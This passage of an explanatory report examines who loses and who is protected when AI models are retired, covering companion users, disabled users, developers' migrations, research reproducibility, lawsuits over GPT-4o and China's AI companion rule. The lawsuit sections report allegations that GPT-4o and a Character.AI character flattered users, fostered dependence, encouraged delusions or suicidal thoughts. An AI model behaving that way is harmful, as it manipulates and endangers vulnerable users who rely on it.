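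Teenagers have fewer ways around such a change than adults, who can replace a lost companion by paying for another service or moving the character elsewhere. A 15-year-old may have no money for a subscription, and rival services may have age limits too. Meta also restricted what minors could do with its AI. The restrictions exist to protect these users, so some of the teenagers who lost most may also have been at greatest risk if they had continued.

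### Isolated people and OpenAI's estimate

Using a companion may leave people with fewer friends to turn to when it disappears. The Replika study that HIIT describes compared the Reddit activity of nearly 2,000 users in the year before and the year after they first mentioned the app. Talayeh Aledavood, who worked on that study and on the comparison of 30 disruptions, thinks that an AI's unfailing support makes human relationships seem more demanding, and that over time "people stop reaching out". If that is right, losing a companion is worse the longer someone has used it.

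Heavy use of general chatbots also goes with isolation. OpenAI and MIT researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't settle whether heavy use made people lonely or lonely people used it heavily. That may not matter much for who is hit hardest by a retirement, because either way the people who rely on a model most tend to be doing badly already.

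OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains the only company estimate of how many people this involves. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) reports that ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

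OpenAI was looking for a particular kind of attachment, such as an exclusive bond with the model that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Someone with a job and plenty of friends could grieve for GPT-4o without fitting that description. OpenAI may also miss people who depend on the model but never show it in a conversation, so the figure could be much lower than the number of people who would mourn a model.

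The estimate could also be too high. OpenAI warns that such conversations are hard to detect, and that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of them. Because the service is so large, wrongly flagging just one in every 1,000 unattached users would add about 800,000 people, or two thirds of the total. OpenAI also says the estimate may change materially as its methods improve.

The 0.15% of users who showed signs of dependence on any ChatGPT model in a given week is close to the 0.1% who OpenAI said were still choosing GPT-4o each day in January 2026. But the second group includes people who chose GPT-4o for any reason, and these figures don't show how many people are in both groups.

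### Disabled and autistic users

Campaigners for GPT-4o often say that its removal hurt disabled people most. Their main evidence is the *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey* (Duchesne and Xu, 2025). Duchesne and Xu both belong to the #keep4o community and say they use GPT-4o as an accessibility aid. They prepared the report for OpenAI and the justice departments of California and Delaware.

The survey, advertised under the #keep4o hashtag on X and on a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT, drew 645 usable responses. About two thirds of the GPT-4o users among them reported a disability, illness or mental health condition. Of those, 65% described the model as a significant or essential aid. Nine in ten of the current users with a condition had tried to replace it as an aid, and 95% of those had found nothing adequate.

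These percentages come from people who were already campaigning or complaining, so they can't be applied to disabled ChatGPT users in general, as Duchesne and Xu acknowledge. Comparisons within the sample are a little more informative, because people with and without conditions came from the same places. When OpenAI was sending some conversations to other models, 55% of current users with conditions said they had lost support they needed at a critical moment, compared with 35% of those without. They were also more likely to expect severe or catastrophic harm from losing GPT-4o for good (64% versus 49%).

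Even those comparisons have problems. Some of the advertisements mentioned accessibility, so disabled people who relied heavily on the model had a particular reason to respond. The two groups also hardly differed in how they rated their functioning and wellbeing out of ten. People with conditions reported a fall of 4.1 points since August 2025, and people without reported a fall of 3.8. Both drops are very large, given that respondents could still select GPT-4o at the time of the survey.

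The boldest claim, which a campaign document by #Keep4o Community (2026) repeats, is that GPT-4o's effect on wellbeing was comparable to that of antidepressants. Duchesne and Xu's survey can't support it. Antidepressant trials randomly give some patients a placebo and compare the two groups. Duchesne and Xu asked people to remember how they had felt before they used GPT-4o, and found that those who said they relied on it more also remembered a bigger improvement. People who are trying to save the model may well remember a bigger improvement than they had.

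Duchesne and Xu reasonably criticize the research by OpenAI and MIT for not measuring how people were doing before they started using AI. Without that baseline, the research can't distinguish people whom ChatGPT harmed from people who were already unwell and used it to cope. For a disabled person, staying at the same level might be a success.

Among the 78 autistic users who answered, 87% said GPT-4o let them communicate naturally without having to "translate", and 54% said its predictable patterns reduced mental effort. If they value these things, a more capable replacement that behaves differently could be worse for them. This may explain why their losses look large, although the evidence is self-reported.

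*Tinged with Heartbreak* (Hollis, 2026) describes one such loss. Andrea, a middle-aged autistic businesswoman, had a six-month relationship with Xander, a Replika companion. She preferred to communicate in writing, and Xander was patient with her style of talking and kept her company through burnout and sensory overload. She described it as her first real friendship in decades. Then an update changed Xander's way of speaking, gender, memories and relationship with her, and a reset restored only the name.

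Andrea tried ChatGPT, Gemini and another companion app, but none of them restored the bond. She couldn't bring herself to delete Xander, so she kept paying for the subscriptions while trying to get her money back. She tried not to cry in front of her husband, and even her therapist, a grief specialist, only sometimes recognised what she was going through. Hollis corresponded with her for about five months but couldn't check her account independently. Her story is an example of how autism can deepen a loss, but we can't tell from one case how often that happens.

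### Blind users and people who depend on voice

For some disabled people, the trouble comes from the buttons and menus around a model. *Serious accessibility regressions in ChatGPT with VoiceOver and NVDA* (Darren12, 2026), a thread on a forum for blind people, describes problems after GPT-5.6 arrived in July. People using NVDA, a program that reads the screen aloud, could no longer reliably select features such as Deep Research on ChatGPT's website, and pressing Enter often turned on the microphone instead. Others in the thread confirmed this, and within hours one suggested simulating a mouse click. That worked on the website, but some of the same options didn't appear at all in the Windows app.

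Sighted subscribers presumably had no such problem, so only some users had to spend several days experimenting after the update. Moving to a new product can also take disabled people longer. The American Foundation for the Blind's *The AI Quagmire* (2026) found that disabled people were more likely than others to meet accessibility barriers while they were learning to use AI. They most often mentioned videos that weren't accessible, confusing material and training that they couldn't do without a mouse. People who face those barriers have to get past them again each time a company replaces a model or redesigns its menus.

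OpenAI's planned switch from Standard and Advanced Voice to GPT-Live raises a similar issue. OpenAI's October 2026 help page *ChatGPT Voice* lists some differences that matter for disabled people.

| What a person might need | What the help page says about GPT-Live |
|---|---|
| Time to finish a sentence | Users can ask it to wait, but long pauses may still make it respond |
| A fixed speaking speed | Users can ask it to slow down, but can't set a precise speed |
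| Help seeing things through the phone's camera | No live video or screen sharing, which only Advanced Voice supports |

GPT-Live may talk over people who speak slowly or with long pauses. An earlier petition, *Ensure Accessibility in OpenAI's Voice Interface* (2025), asked OpenAI either to keep Standard Voice or to offer an alternative that respects "diverse speech patterns". Blind users will lose the ability to point a phone at a room and ask ChatGPT what is there unless OpenAI adds live video to GPT-Live before retiring Advanced Voice.

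Individual accounts suggest who else might be affected. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Improving Accessibility for Disabled Users in ChatGPT*, a person with Parkinson's disease said they needed a clear, expressive voice because a robotic one was harder to follow. In another thread, *How are blind people using OpenAI technology?*, someone wrote that their blind father loved talking to ChatGPT but needed help to start because his screen reader didn't read out the buttons.

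Voice users are a small group even among campaigners. In Duchesne and Xu's survey, 62 of the 421 current GPT-4o users used voice regularly. Six of those gave motor or visual limitations as a reason, but 34 said voice was essential for how they process information.

### Free and paying users

Companies tend to reduce the loss for paying users. OpenAI gave GPT-4o back only to subscribers, and access to GPT-Live also depends on the plan: free users get limited access to a version called GPT-Live-1.1 Quip, Plus subscribers get three hours of GPT-Live-1.1 in any 24 hours, and those who pay $200 a month have no time limit. Yet Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that subscribers value AI tools only slightly more than other users do, so free users may lose nearly as much and get less back.

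MoveOn's petition *Bring Back Free ChatGPT Voice Chat* objects to time limits and paywalls because not everyone can afford a subscription, and says that many people use voice chat to cope with anxiety, depression and isolation. A petition can show that some people feel this way, but not how many.

Free users may also hear about a change later. When Chai limited its service and blocked free use in certain countries, people first found out by running into the limits in the app. The company explained the changes afterwards, through Reddit comments and other channels.

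Paying doesn't guarantee protection, as Andrea found. It can add to the loss, since a subscriber who can't give up an altered companion keeps paying for it.

### Users outside English

Most of the evidence comes from English-speaking forums. Lai studied only English posts, and Do and colleagues used software trained on English-language Reddit communities. Duchesne and Xu distributed their survey worldwide but wrote it only in English. To check that people were paying attention, they asked which answer started with the letter F. This question made no sense to people reading a Japanese translation, so the researchers had to make an exception for them.

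The losses extend beyond English speakers. Wu found posts under #keep4o in 38 languages, and Sixth Tone has interviewed people in China who lost AI agents. One of them, a woman surnamed Chen, had used the chatbot Doubao to build a character based on an ex-boyfriend she could no longer talk to. She described his background and way of speaking and uploaded recordings of his voice. By the time the agent shut down, they had exchanged more than 35,000 messages. She said the agent had let her say things she had bottled up, and she thought of the two of them as living "in a parallel universe".

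## What do developers, businesses and researchers bear?

For companies that build on a model, the harm of losing it is practical rather than emotional. They have to replace it by a set date or their products stop working. The switch mostly takes up staff time, but it also causes some errors for their customers.

### Moving a product to a new model

A company replacing an old model first has to find every place where its software calls it, including forgotten tests and tools that a contractor built years ago. It then chooses a new model, rewrites its prompts to suit that model, checks that its software can still read the output, and reruns old cases to see what has changed. If it had fine-tuned the old model, it has to fine-tune the new one on its examples again. In a regulated field such as medicine, it may also have to document the changed product and get new approval before using it on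 patients.

In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe how their employer, the software company Verint, replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a product that answers questions from call-centre staff. The product handles 5.3 million chats a month across six regions. Verint has more than a dozen products that use language models, and retirements have forced it to replace models about once a year.

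Only 11 models passed Verint's checks on matters such as bias, privacy, licensing, cost and regional availability. Two of them couldn't reliably write their answers in XML, a structured format the product needs, and the team rejected four more for accuracy or speed. None of the remaining five could both process files and run in every region, as Claude 3 Haiku could, so Verint replaced it with two models.

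Testing the candidate models took human judgement as well as software. Three people graded 146 answers together to find out how far they could trust automatic scoring. On Verint's own test questions, even the best automatic scorer accepted roughly 38% of the wrong answers, so the team had to correct for its mistakes statistically. The team also tried three ways of rewriting the instructions for one of the new models, and none was clearly better than the original.

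Verint expected the new system to be faster, cheaper and at least as good as the old one. Its customers may well have gained from the retirement, and the savings may eventually cover the staff time. But Verint had people who could design a statistical test, while a six-person firm like the one behind Tenantline, the invented letter-drafting app, would have to rely on a few hundred old cases and whatever its developers noticed.

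### Repairs that come too late

Many developers change models only after the old one has been retired. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and found 3,933 changes that moved software off retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Two people checked a sample by hand, and Kim adjusted the estimates for the errors they found.

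About 82% of the moves came after the shutdown date, and the median move came 39 days after it. Some of the apps may not have been in use, so a late move doesn't always mean that an app had broken. Of the late moves that the checkers confirmed as genuine, 40% repaired something that had failed. Popular projects were as late as obscure ones, and projects that had already been through one retirement were no more likely to be on time for the next.

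In about 8% of the confirmed moves, the software had hidden the failure from its users. One app that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time, and its users had no way to know that no model was producing the answer. In another project, the AI analysis failed unnoticed for weeks after Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The amount of new code depended on how deeply the developers had built the model into the app.

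| Kind of app | Files changed (median) | Lines of code added (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Sends written instructions to a model | 2 | 6 |
| Lets the model use tools or act as an agent | 5 | 63 |
| Has the model search a store of documents | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 |

The last figure comes from only 62 apps. In the cases checked by hand, the three more complex kinds all needed a few hundred lines, and the order among them was less clear. Counting lines of code also leaves out the time developers spend testing. Only 4.5% of the developers' notes on these changes mentioned a set of tests, so many developers may have just changed the model's name without checking the results.

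Longer notice seems to help, but it isn't enough on its own. Only 13% of the moves off OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice, came late, but 97% of the moves off an early GPT-4 model that could read images were late despite six months' notice. Sometimes there is no notice. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and that the company had to disable two models abruptly for all its customers.

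Kim studied public code, much of which probably belongs to hobbyists, so businesses with paying customers may do better. But a retirement can also break tools used by people who write no code. When the Assistants API shut down on 26 August 2026, the automation service Zapier withdrew the steps that depended on it the same day, according to Kilo, which sells a coding tool and promotes it as a hedge against such events. Small businesses that had never thought of themselves as OpenAI's customers found that their automations had stopped.

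A silent change to the model behind an alias is harder to study. The app keeps answering, but some of the answers are now wrong. Because no request fails and no model's name disappears, the developer may never record a repair. Kim's search for the names of retired models would miss these cases.

### Errors that a better average can hide

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the number of all cases. Suppose Tenantline's developers test an old and a new model on the same 1,000 cases:

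| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| **Old model wrong** | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| **Total** | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

Across 1,000 cases, accuracy rises from 80% to 85% because 110 cases are newly right and 60 are newly wrong. The negative flip rate, the share of cases that are newly wrong, is 6%. The same gain could have come from 50 newly right cases and none newly wrong, or from 200 newly right and 150 newly wrong. Developers can't tell from accuracy alone which of these happened.

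The 60 flips may also fall mostly on one group. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 cases come from a housing association that writes to its tenants in Welsh, and the new model's Welsh is worse:

| Customer | Cases | Right before | Newly right | Newly wrong | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh-language association | 100 | 80 | 5 | 45 | 40 |
| All the others | 900 | 720 | 105 | 15 | 810 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 90% for most customers but falls from 80% to 40% for the Welsh-language association. If the developers look only at overall accuracy, they will announce an improvement, even though the association now gets more bad letters than good ones. The same could happen with a single task, such as letters about gas, or with a customer whose software accepts dates in only one format.

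The rate of negative flips depends on what researchers divide by. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by only the number of cases that the old model got right, which would make the rate here 60/800, or 7.5%.

### How often new versions get worse at something

A model can answer the same question correctly one minute and wrongly the next, so a single test can't separate a real loss from bad luck. Xu and Wu (*What Aggregate Scores Miss*, 2026) therefore asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance. As a check, they shuffled the answers between the old and new models 1,000 times, and the method found no false changes.

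| Upgrade and type of question | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5** | | | |
| Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| **GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol** | | | |
| Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
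| Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

GPT-5.5 scored higher on average than GPT-5.4 on all three tests, but it was reliably worse on 5% to 8.3% of the questions. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored lower than GPT-5.5 on two of the tests.

The 3.9-point drop in following instructions was almost entirely due to formatting. It shrank to 0.04 points when Xu and Wu used a lenient scorer that overlooked small differences in layout. A person reading the replies in a chat might not notice the difference, but a program that expects an exact format could reject them, so this kind of regression hurts businesses more than people who just talk to the model.

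These percentages are probably higher than they would be for everyday work, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models still made many mistakes. They also sent every model the same requests, whereas a developer could recover some of the losses by rewriting the instructions, though one who calls an alias may not know that they need rewriting.

Similar losses occur in other kinds of work. Companies use models to judge whether a document is relevant to a search. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared such judgements with human ones across several model families. In every family, newer versions got some cases wrong that older ones had got right. The researchers concluded that developers can't treat a new version as a drop-in replacement.

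Some flips are on easy questions. In one of Sheng and Lu's examples, a teacher takes five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, and each class has 15 students who pay $15. The old model correctly worked out that the 33 classes bring in $7,425 a week. The new one answered $2,925, which is the total for one weekday plus Saturday.

Sheng and Lu looked for early warning signs of such cases, so that software could send them back to the old model. Some signs helped, but none worked best for every task and every update. Their method also requires access to the internals of both models, which companies that sell closed models don't give. It stops working once the old model is retired, because it needs that model to still be running.

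### Why researchers can't repeat an experiment

Scientists check a published result by repeating the experiment. If the experiment used a closed model, only the provider has the weights, so nobody else can repeat it after the model is retired, however carefully the paper describes the method. Researchers can try a newer model, but if they get a different result, they can't tell whether the original finding was wrong or the new model behaves differently.

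OpenAI removed the alias "chatgpt-4o-latest" from its API in February 2026. This is an especially bad case because, as Wu found, no fixed snapshot of the later GPT-4o exists. A psychologist who used the alias in 2025 to study why people became attached to GPT-4o can't repeat the work on the same model. Even before the removal, two researchers who called the alias six months apart may have been testing different versions. Anyone who wants to check whether the final GPT-4o was warmer than its successors has to rely on saved conversations or test an older version.

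Much of the research on language models has used models that their providers later deprecated or shut down. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli et al., 2026) examined 74,029 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive for research on language and computing. Of these, 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 71.6% of those papers had used at least one model that its provider had since deprecated, and 34.3% had used at least one that no longer worked. For 1,348 papers, none of the closed models they used from the three companies still worked.

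The figures are probably higher now. GPT-4, which 6,513 of the papers used, was still running in June, but OpenAI had scheduled its shutdown for 23 October 2026. The extent is hard to establish because only 14% of the mentions of closed models included the exact snapshot. If a paper lists only "ChatGPT", readers don't have enough information to repeat the study, even if the model still exists.

*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,242 biomedical papers that named a specific model. About 42% of the mentions were of models retired before publication or due to be retired within two years after it. Peer review can take up much of the time a model is available. A third of the 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after Anthropic had retired it.

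That 42% is also out of date. When Wolfrath and colleagues collected their data, GPT-4o had no retirement date in the API, so they counted none of the 1,302 GPT-4o papers as at risk. OpenAI has since set a retirement date in January 2027, within two years of many of those papers. Wolfrath and colleagues also used a GPT-4o snapshot to read the abstracts for their study, so part of their work will soon be impossible to repeat.

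A paper that nobody can rerun isn't necessarily wrong, and some of these papers may have used a closed model only for a minor step. Retirement is also only one obstacle to rerunning a study. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) tried to repeat studies of how well commercial models handle programming tasks. Only five of 69 were fit to attempt, and none of the five could be fully reproduced. The causes included deprecated models, missing instructions and code that wouldn't run. Better record-keeping could fix the missing instructions and broken code, but it can't restore a retired model.

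Dong and colleagues want researchers to plan for a model's retirement when they publish. Researchers could release the model's raw answers, repeat the main test on an open-weight model, or state that nobody will be able to replicate the work exactly. Xu and Wu released every response they collected, so others can score the answers differently or look for mistakes. But nobody can use saved answers to ask the old model a new question.

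### Keeping an open-weight model running

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A university or business with a copy can keep using the same version as long as it has a computer that can run it, even if the developer stops supporting the model. A company that has fine-tuned an open-weight model can keep its customised version too, and so avoid the most laborious kind of migration in Kim's study.

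The holder pays for this continuity. Small models are cheap to run, and Kilo notes that the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models fits on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. The larger one needs a graphics card with 80 GB. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, so even at half a byte per weight, a user would need ten of those cards just to hold it, as well as people to maintain the machines.

Those costs limit who benefits. In the papers that Dong and colleagues examined, models with seven or eight billion weights made up 44% of open-weight mentions where the model's size was known. The largest models, with more than 70 billion weights, were concentrated in fewer institutions. Researchers in richer countries tended to use open-weight models more, although this doesn't show that wealth was the reason.

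Open weights also don't guarantee that someone who rents access to a model can keep using it. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), researchers returned to the service they had used for a study about two months earlier and found that 10 of the 15 models they had named were gone. One of them was Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google. Its weights are public, so someone could still download it and run it elsewhere, but they would have to set it up and check that it behaved the same way.

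Open-weight models may not be good enough for every job, though Wolfrath and colleagues cite studies in which such models matched closed ones at tasks such as summarising medical evidence. Verint's main choice, Qwen3-32B, also has open weights. If Verint runs its own copy, no provider can force it to switch, and it can keep the model until it finds a better one.

### Who absorbs the cost and who passes it on

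Providers seem to pay little of the cost of migration. In Kim's study, only 8% of the developers who named their new model had moved to a different provider, while another 16% had added a second one. Most took the replacement their existing provider suggested. They may have been satisfied, or they may only have wanted to avoid the extra work of switching companies. Either way, a provider that retires a model can expect to keep most of its customers, so it has little commercial reason to help them pay for the move.

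App builders can absorb the cost, as Verint apparently did, or pass it on to their customers. Researchers have no customers to charge, so they or their funders pay for any work they repeat on a new model. If they don't repeat it, later researchers can't check the original result.

When OpenAI cut off Janitor AI, an app for role-play with AI characters, almost the full effect reached the app's users. Semafor's *The NSFW chatbot app hooking Gen Z on AI boyfriends* (2023) reports that the app launched in June 2023, ran on OpenAI's models and had a million users within 17 days. Much of the role-play was sexual, which OpenAI's rules forbade. OpenAI sent the owners a cease-and-desist letter in July and cut off the app's access.

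The founder, Jan Zoltkowski, set out to raise money and build a replacement by training an open-source model on users' past conversations on the app. Some users mourned their characters online. Others connected their own OpenAI accounts to the app and paid up to 12 cents for every 750 words the model wrote. At that price, someone who read 7,500 words an evening would pay about $36 a month. These users also risked a ban from OpenAI, which had already banned one woman.

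OpenAI lost some revenue, and Zoltkowski lost the model the business depended on. Zoltkowski had chosen to build an erotic app on a model whose provider prohibited that use, but the users bore much of the harm. They had no contract with OpenAI until they signed one to get their characters back.

Users of Cursor, a popular coding tool, faced a milder version of this in 2026. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI announced on 28 August that it intended to stop supplying its models to the tool on 12 November. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, and acknowledged that developers would be most affected. They too could have connected their own OpenAI accounts and paid standard prices.

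Cursor could fall back on its own model, which Kilo says it had built from open weights. Its users had about eleven weeks to test alternatives for any automated work that relied on OpenAI's models. When the deadline came, OpenAI extended it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*, reports that on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement that kept the models in the tool, by then renamed Grok Build. Developers who had prepared on time had done unnecessary work, while those who had waited lost nothing.

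## Who is protected when a model or feature is withdrawn for safety?

The last row of the incidence table covers people who are better off after a withdrawal. They seldom know it, so they can't describe the benefit the way someone who has lost an AI companion can describe the loss. A teenager who would have had a dangerous conversation with the model, for example, may never know it was prevented. Safety or legal compliance was a reason for half of the 30 disruptions that Do and colleagues collected, so leaving this row empty would make many withdrawals look worse than they are.

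### The families' lawsuits over GPT-4o

The best-known allegations concern GPT-4o, which many people asked OpenAI to keep. On 6 November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against the company in California on behalf of six adults and one teenager. Fortune (2025) reports that the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* (2025), some plaintiffs are families of people who died by suicide. Others say ChatGPT drew them into delusions that led to involuntary commitment, debt or professional disgrace.

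In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve product liability cases against OpenAI (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers say the cases arise from GPT-4o (Tech Justice Law, *Case Update*). Their motion discussed eight cases, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the five that involve deaths. The people who died were 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, so a ban on under-18s would have covered only two of them.

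The number of cases has grown since. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported about two dozen in July, and plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge that there could soon be 50 or more. On 14 October, Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026) says that he had no history of mental health problems, and that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering.

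On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. In a separate federal case, over a man who killed his mother and then himself, a judge refused in April to dismiss or pause the suit, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling lets the case continue but is not a finding that the allegations are true.

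OpenAI replied to the coordinated cases in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). It asked people to reserve judgement because, it said, the first filings in such cases often leave out many of the circumstances. It also pointed to the parental controls it introduced in September 2025 and to a planned feature that would alert a contact chosen by an adult user. The request to reserve judgement clearly serves OpenAI's interests, but it is reasonable because a suicide usually has several causes, and so far the public has mostly seen the parts of the conversations that the families' lawyers chose to quote.

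Lawsuits are no better than forum posts for estimating a rate of harm, so a few dozen among more than 900 million weekly users don't show that harm is rare. Some bereaved families never see what a relative typed into a chatbot, and many of those who do won't sue. But some people who have sued may turn out to be wrong about the cause.

### The states' lawsuits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Florida had sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public, and parents in particular, by saying ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They give examples of ChatGPT encouraging delusions, offering dangerous medical advice, and assisting or failing to discourage suicide and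 violence. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

Deception should be easier to prove than the families' claims, because the states can win without showing that ChatGPT caused any particular death. A win for the states therefore wouldn't establish how many people GPT-4o harmed.

The states argue that OpenAI used flattery and imitated human emotion to keep people talking and make them dependent. The #keep4o protesters described much the same behaviour as warmth. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states are seeking orders to change how ChatGPT works, as well as penalties and damages. If they get those orders, more users may lose the behaviour the protesters valued.

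According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI says that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. In August it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger safeguards. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) notes that everything the states allege may date from before that launch. The states reply that it is far from clear the current version is less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, found in October that some of the new protections don't work as intended, and urged OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until they do.

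### Whether the newer models are safer

GPT-4o's retirement protected people only if the model was doing harm and its replacements do less. The public evidence on the replacements comes mostly from tests. In Keeman and Keeman's scripted conversations, the newer models noticed a crisis more reliably than GPT-4o but gave unsafe advice more readily. OpenAI says it now tests its models on long simulated conversations about mental health. This is sensible because a model can get worse as a conversation goes on, but the company is testing its own product.

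None of this shows that fewer people have come to harm. The lawsuits can't show it either, because families sue months or years after a death, so a case filed in late 2026 may concern a conversation from 2025. A fall in deaths among users would be better evidence, but to be convincing it would have to be adjusted for changes in the number and makeup of ChatGPT's users.

If withdrawing GPT-4o did protect people, most of the protection probably came well before its retirement, when OpenAI removed it for free users and began sending conversations that showed distress to other models. By February 2026, almost everyone still using GPT-4o in ordinary chats had deliberately chosen it, so almost anyone the retirement could directly protect also lost a model they had chosen.

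### Character.AI and teenagers

To protect under-18s, Character.AI barred them from open-ended chats in late 2025, after a few weeks of limiting them to two hours a day. The suicide of a 14-year-old in Florida helped prompt the ban. His mother sued Character.AI and Google, alleging that he had become deeply attached to a character that subtly encouraged his suicidal thoughts. The parties have settled, so a court won't decide whether she was right (Singer and Sheehan, 2026, *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*).

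Character.AI's ban was much better targeted than Replika's worldwide removal of erotic role-play, because adults kept their characters. Teenagers had about a month to adjust, and the time limit gave the heaviest users a reason to start cutting down.

The ban's effect on those teenagers is much less clear. Some found losing access highly distressing, but there is no good evidence of how many, or for how long. There is even less evidence of how many the ban helped. Some may have slept more or gone back to their friends, and others may have moved to an app with fewer safeguards or lied about their age.

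The cut-off at 18 would make the ban's effects fairly easy to study. Users just under 18 lost open-ended chat while those just over 18 kept it, though the two groups are otherwise much alike. Researchers could ask both groups about their sleep, mood and friendships before and after the ban, and compare the changes. Finding these users would be hard without the company's help.

### What China's rule requires

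Singer and Sheehan report that Chinese policy experts, too, often cited the Florida case while their government was preparing a rule on AI companions. No similar death in China had received as much publicity. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft at the end of 2025. On 10 April 2026 it and four other agencies issued the final version, the Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interaction Services, which took effect on 15 July.

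The rule covers AI services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style to provide ongoing emotional interaction to the public. It exempts customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, unless they involve such interaction. City-Yuwa, a Japanese law firm, has translated the full text, and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises it article by article. The main duties depend on who the user is.

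| User | What a provider must do |
|---|---|
| Anyone under 18 | Offer no virtual partners or relatives; provide a mode for minors with time limits and alerts for guardians |
| Anyone under 14 | Get a parent's or guardian's consent for any other humanlike service |
| Older people | Give guidance on healthy use and display clear warnings about risks |
| Everyone | Give a reminder after every two hours of continuous use and a warning at signs of dependence; let people copy their chat history; step in if someone's life is in danger |

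Providers also may not indulge users of any age to the point of emotional dependence, or make replacing human contact a goal of the service. They must assess the safety of a humanlike service before launching it and report to the provincial regulator. When they close one, they must tell users in advance, or announce it promptly if they can't, but the rule sets no minimum notice period.

Between the draft and the final rule, the government tightened some restrictions for minors and loosened some for older people. The draft would have let minors use companion services with a guardian's permission, but the final rule bans virtual partners and relatives for all minors. The draft would also have stopped an AI from imitating an elderly user's relatives. The final rule has no such ban, so a widow can still talk to an imitation of her husband if a company is willing to provide one.

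### The closures of July 2026

Few of the large companies were willing to keep offering user-made characters. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen are China's two largest AI apps, with about 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March 2026. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that both closed their user-made characters on 15 July, about ten days after announcing the change. Tencent's Yuanbao had already closed its own on 30 June.

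Doubao sent its users to Maoxiang, a ByteDance app built for chatting with characters, and gave them until 15 October to move. According to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*, users doubted that the characters would be the same, because the two apps' servers aren't connected. One of them, surnamed Tang, had used Doubao's characters to write stories. She gave up on Maoxiang because it showed advertisements and its AI kept breaking character.

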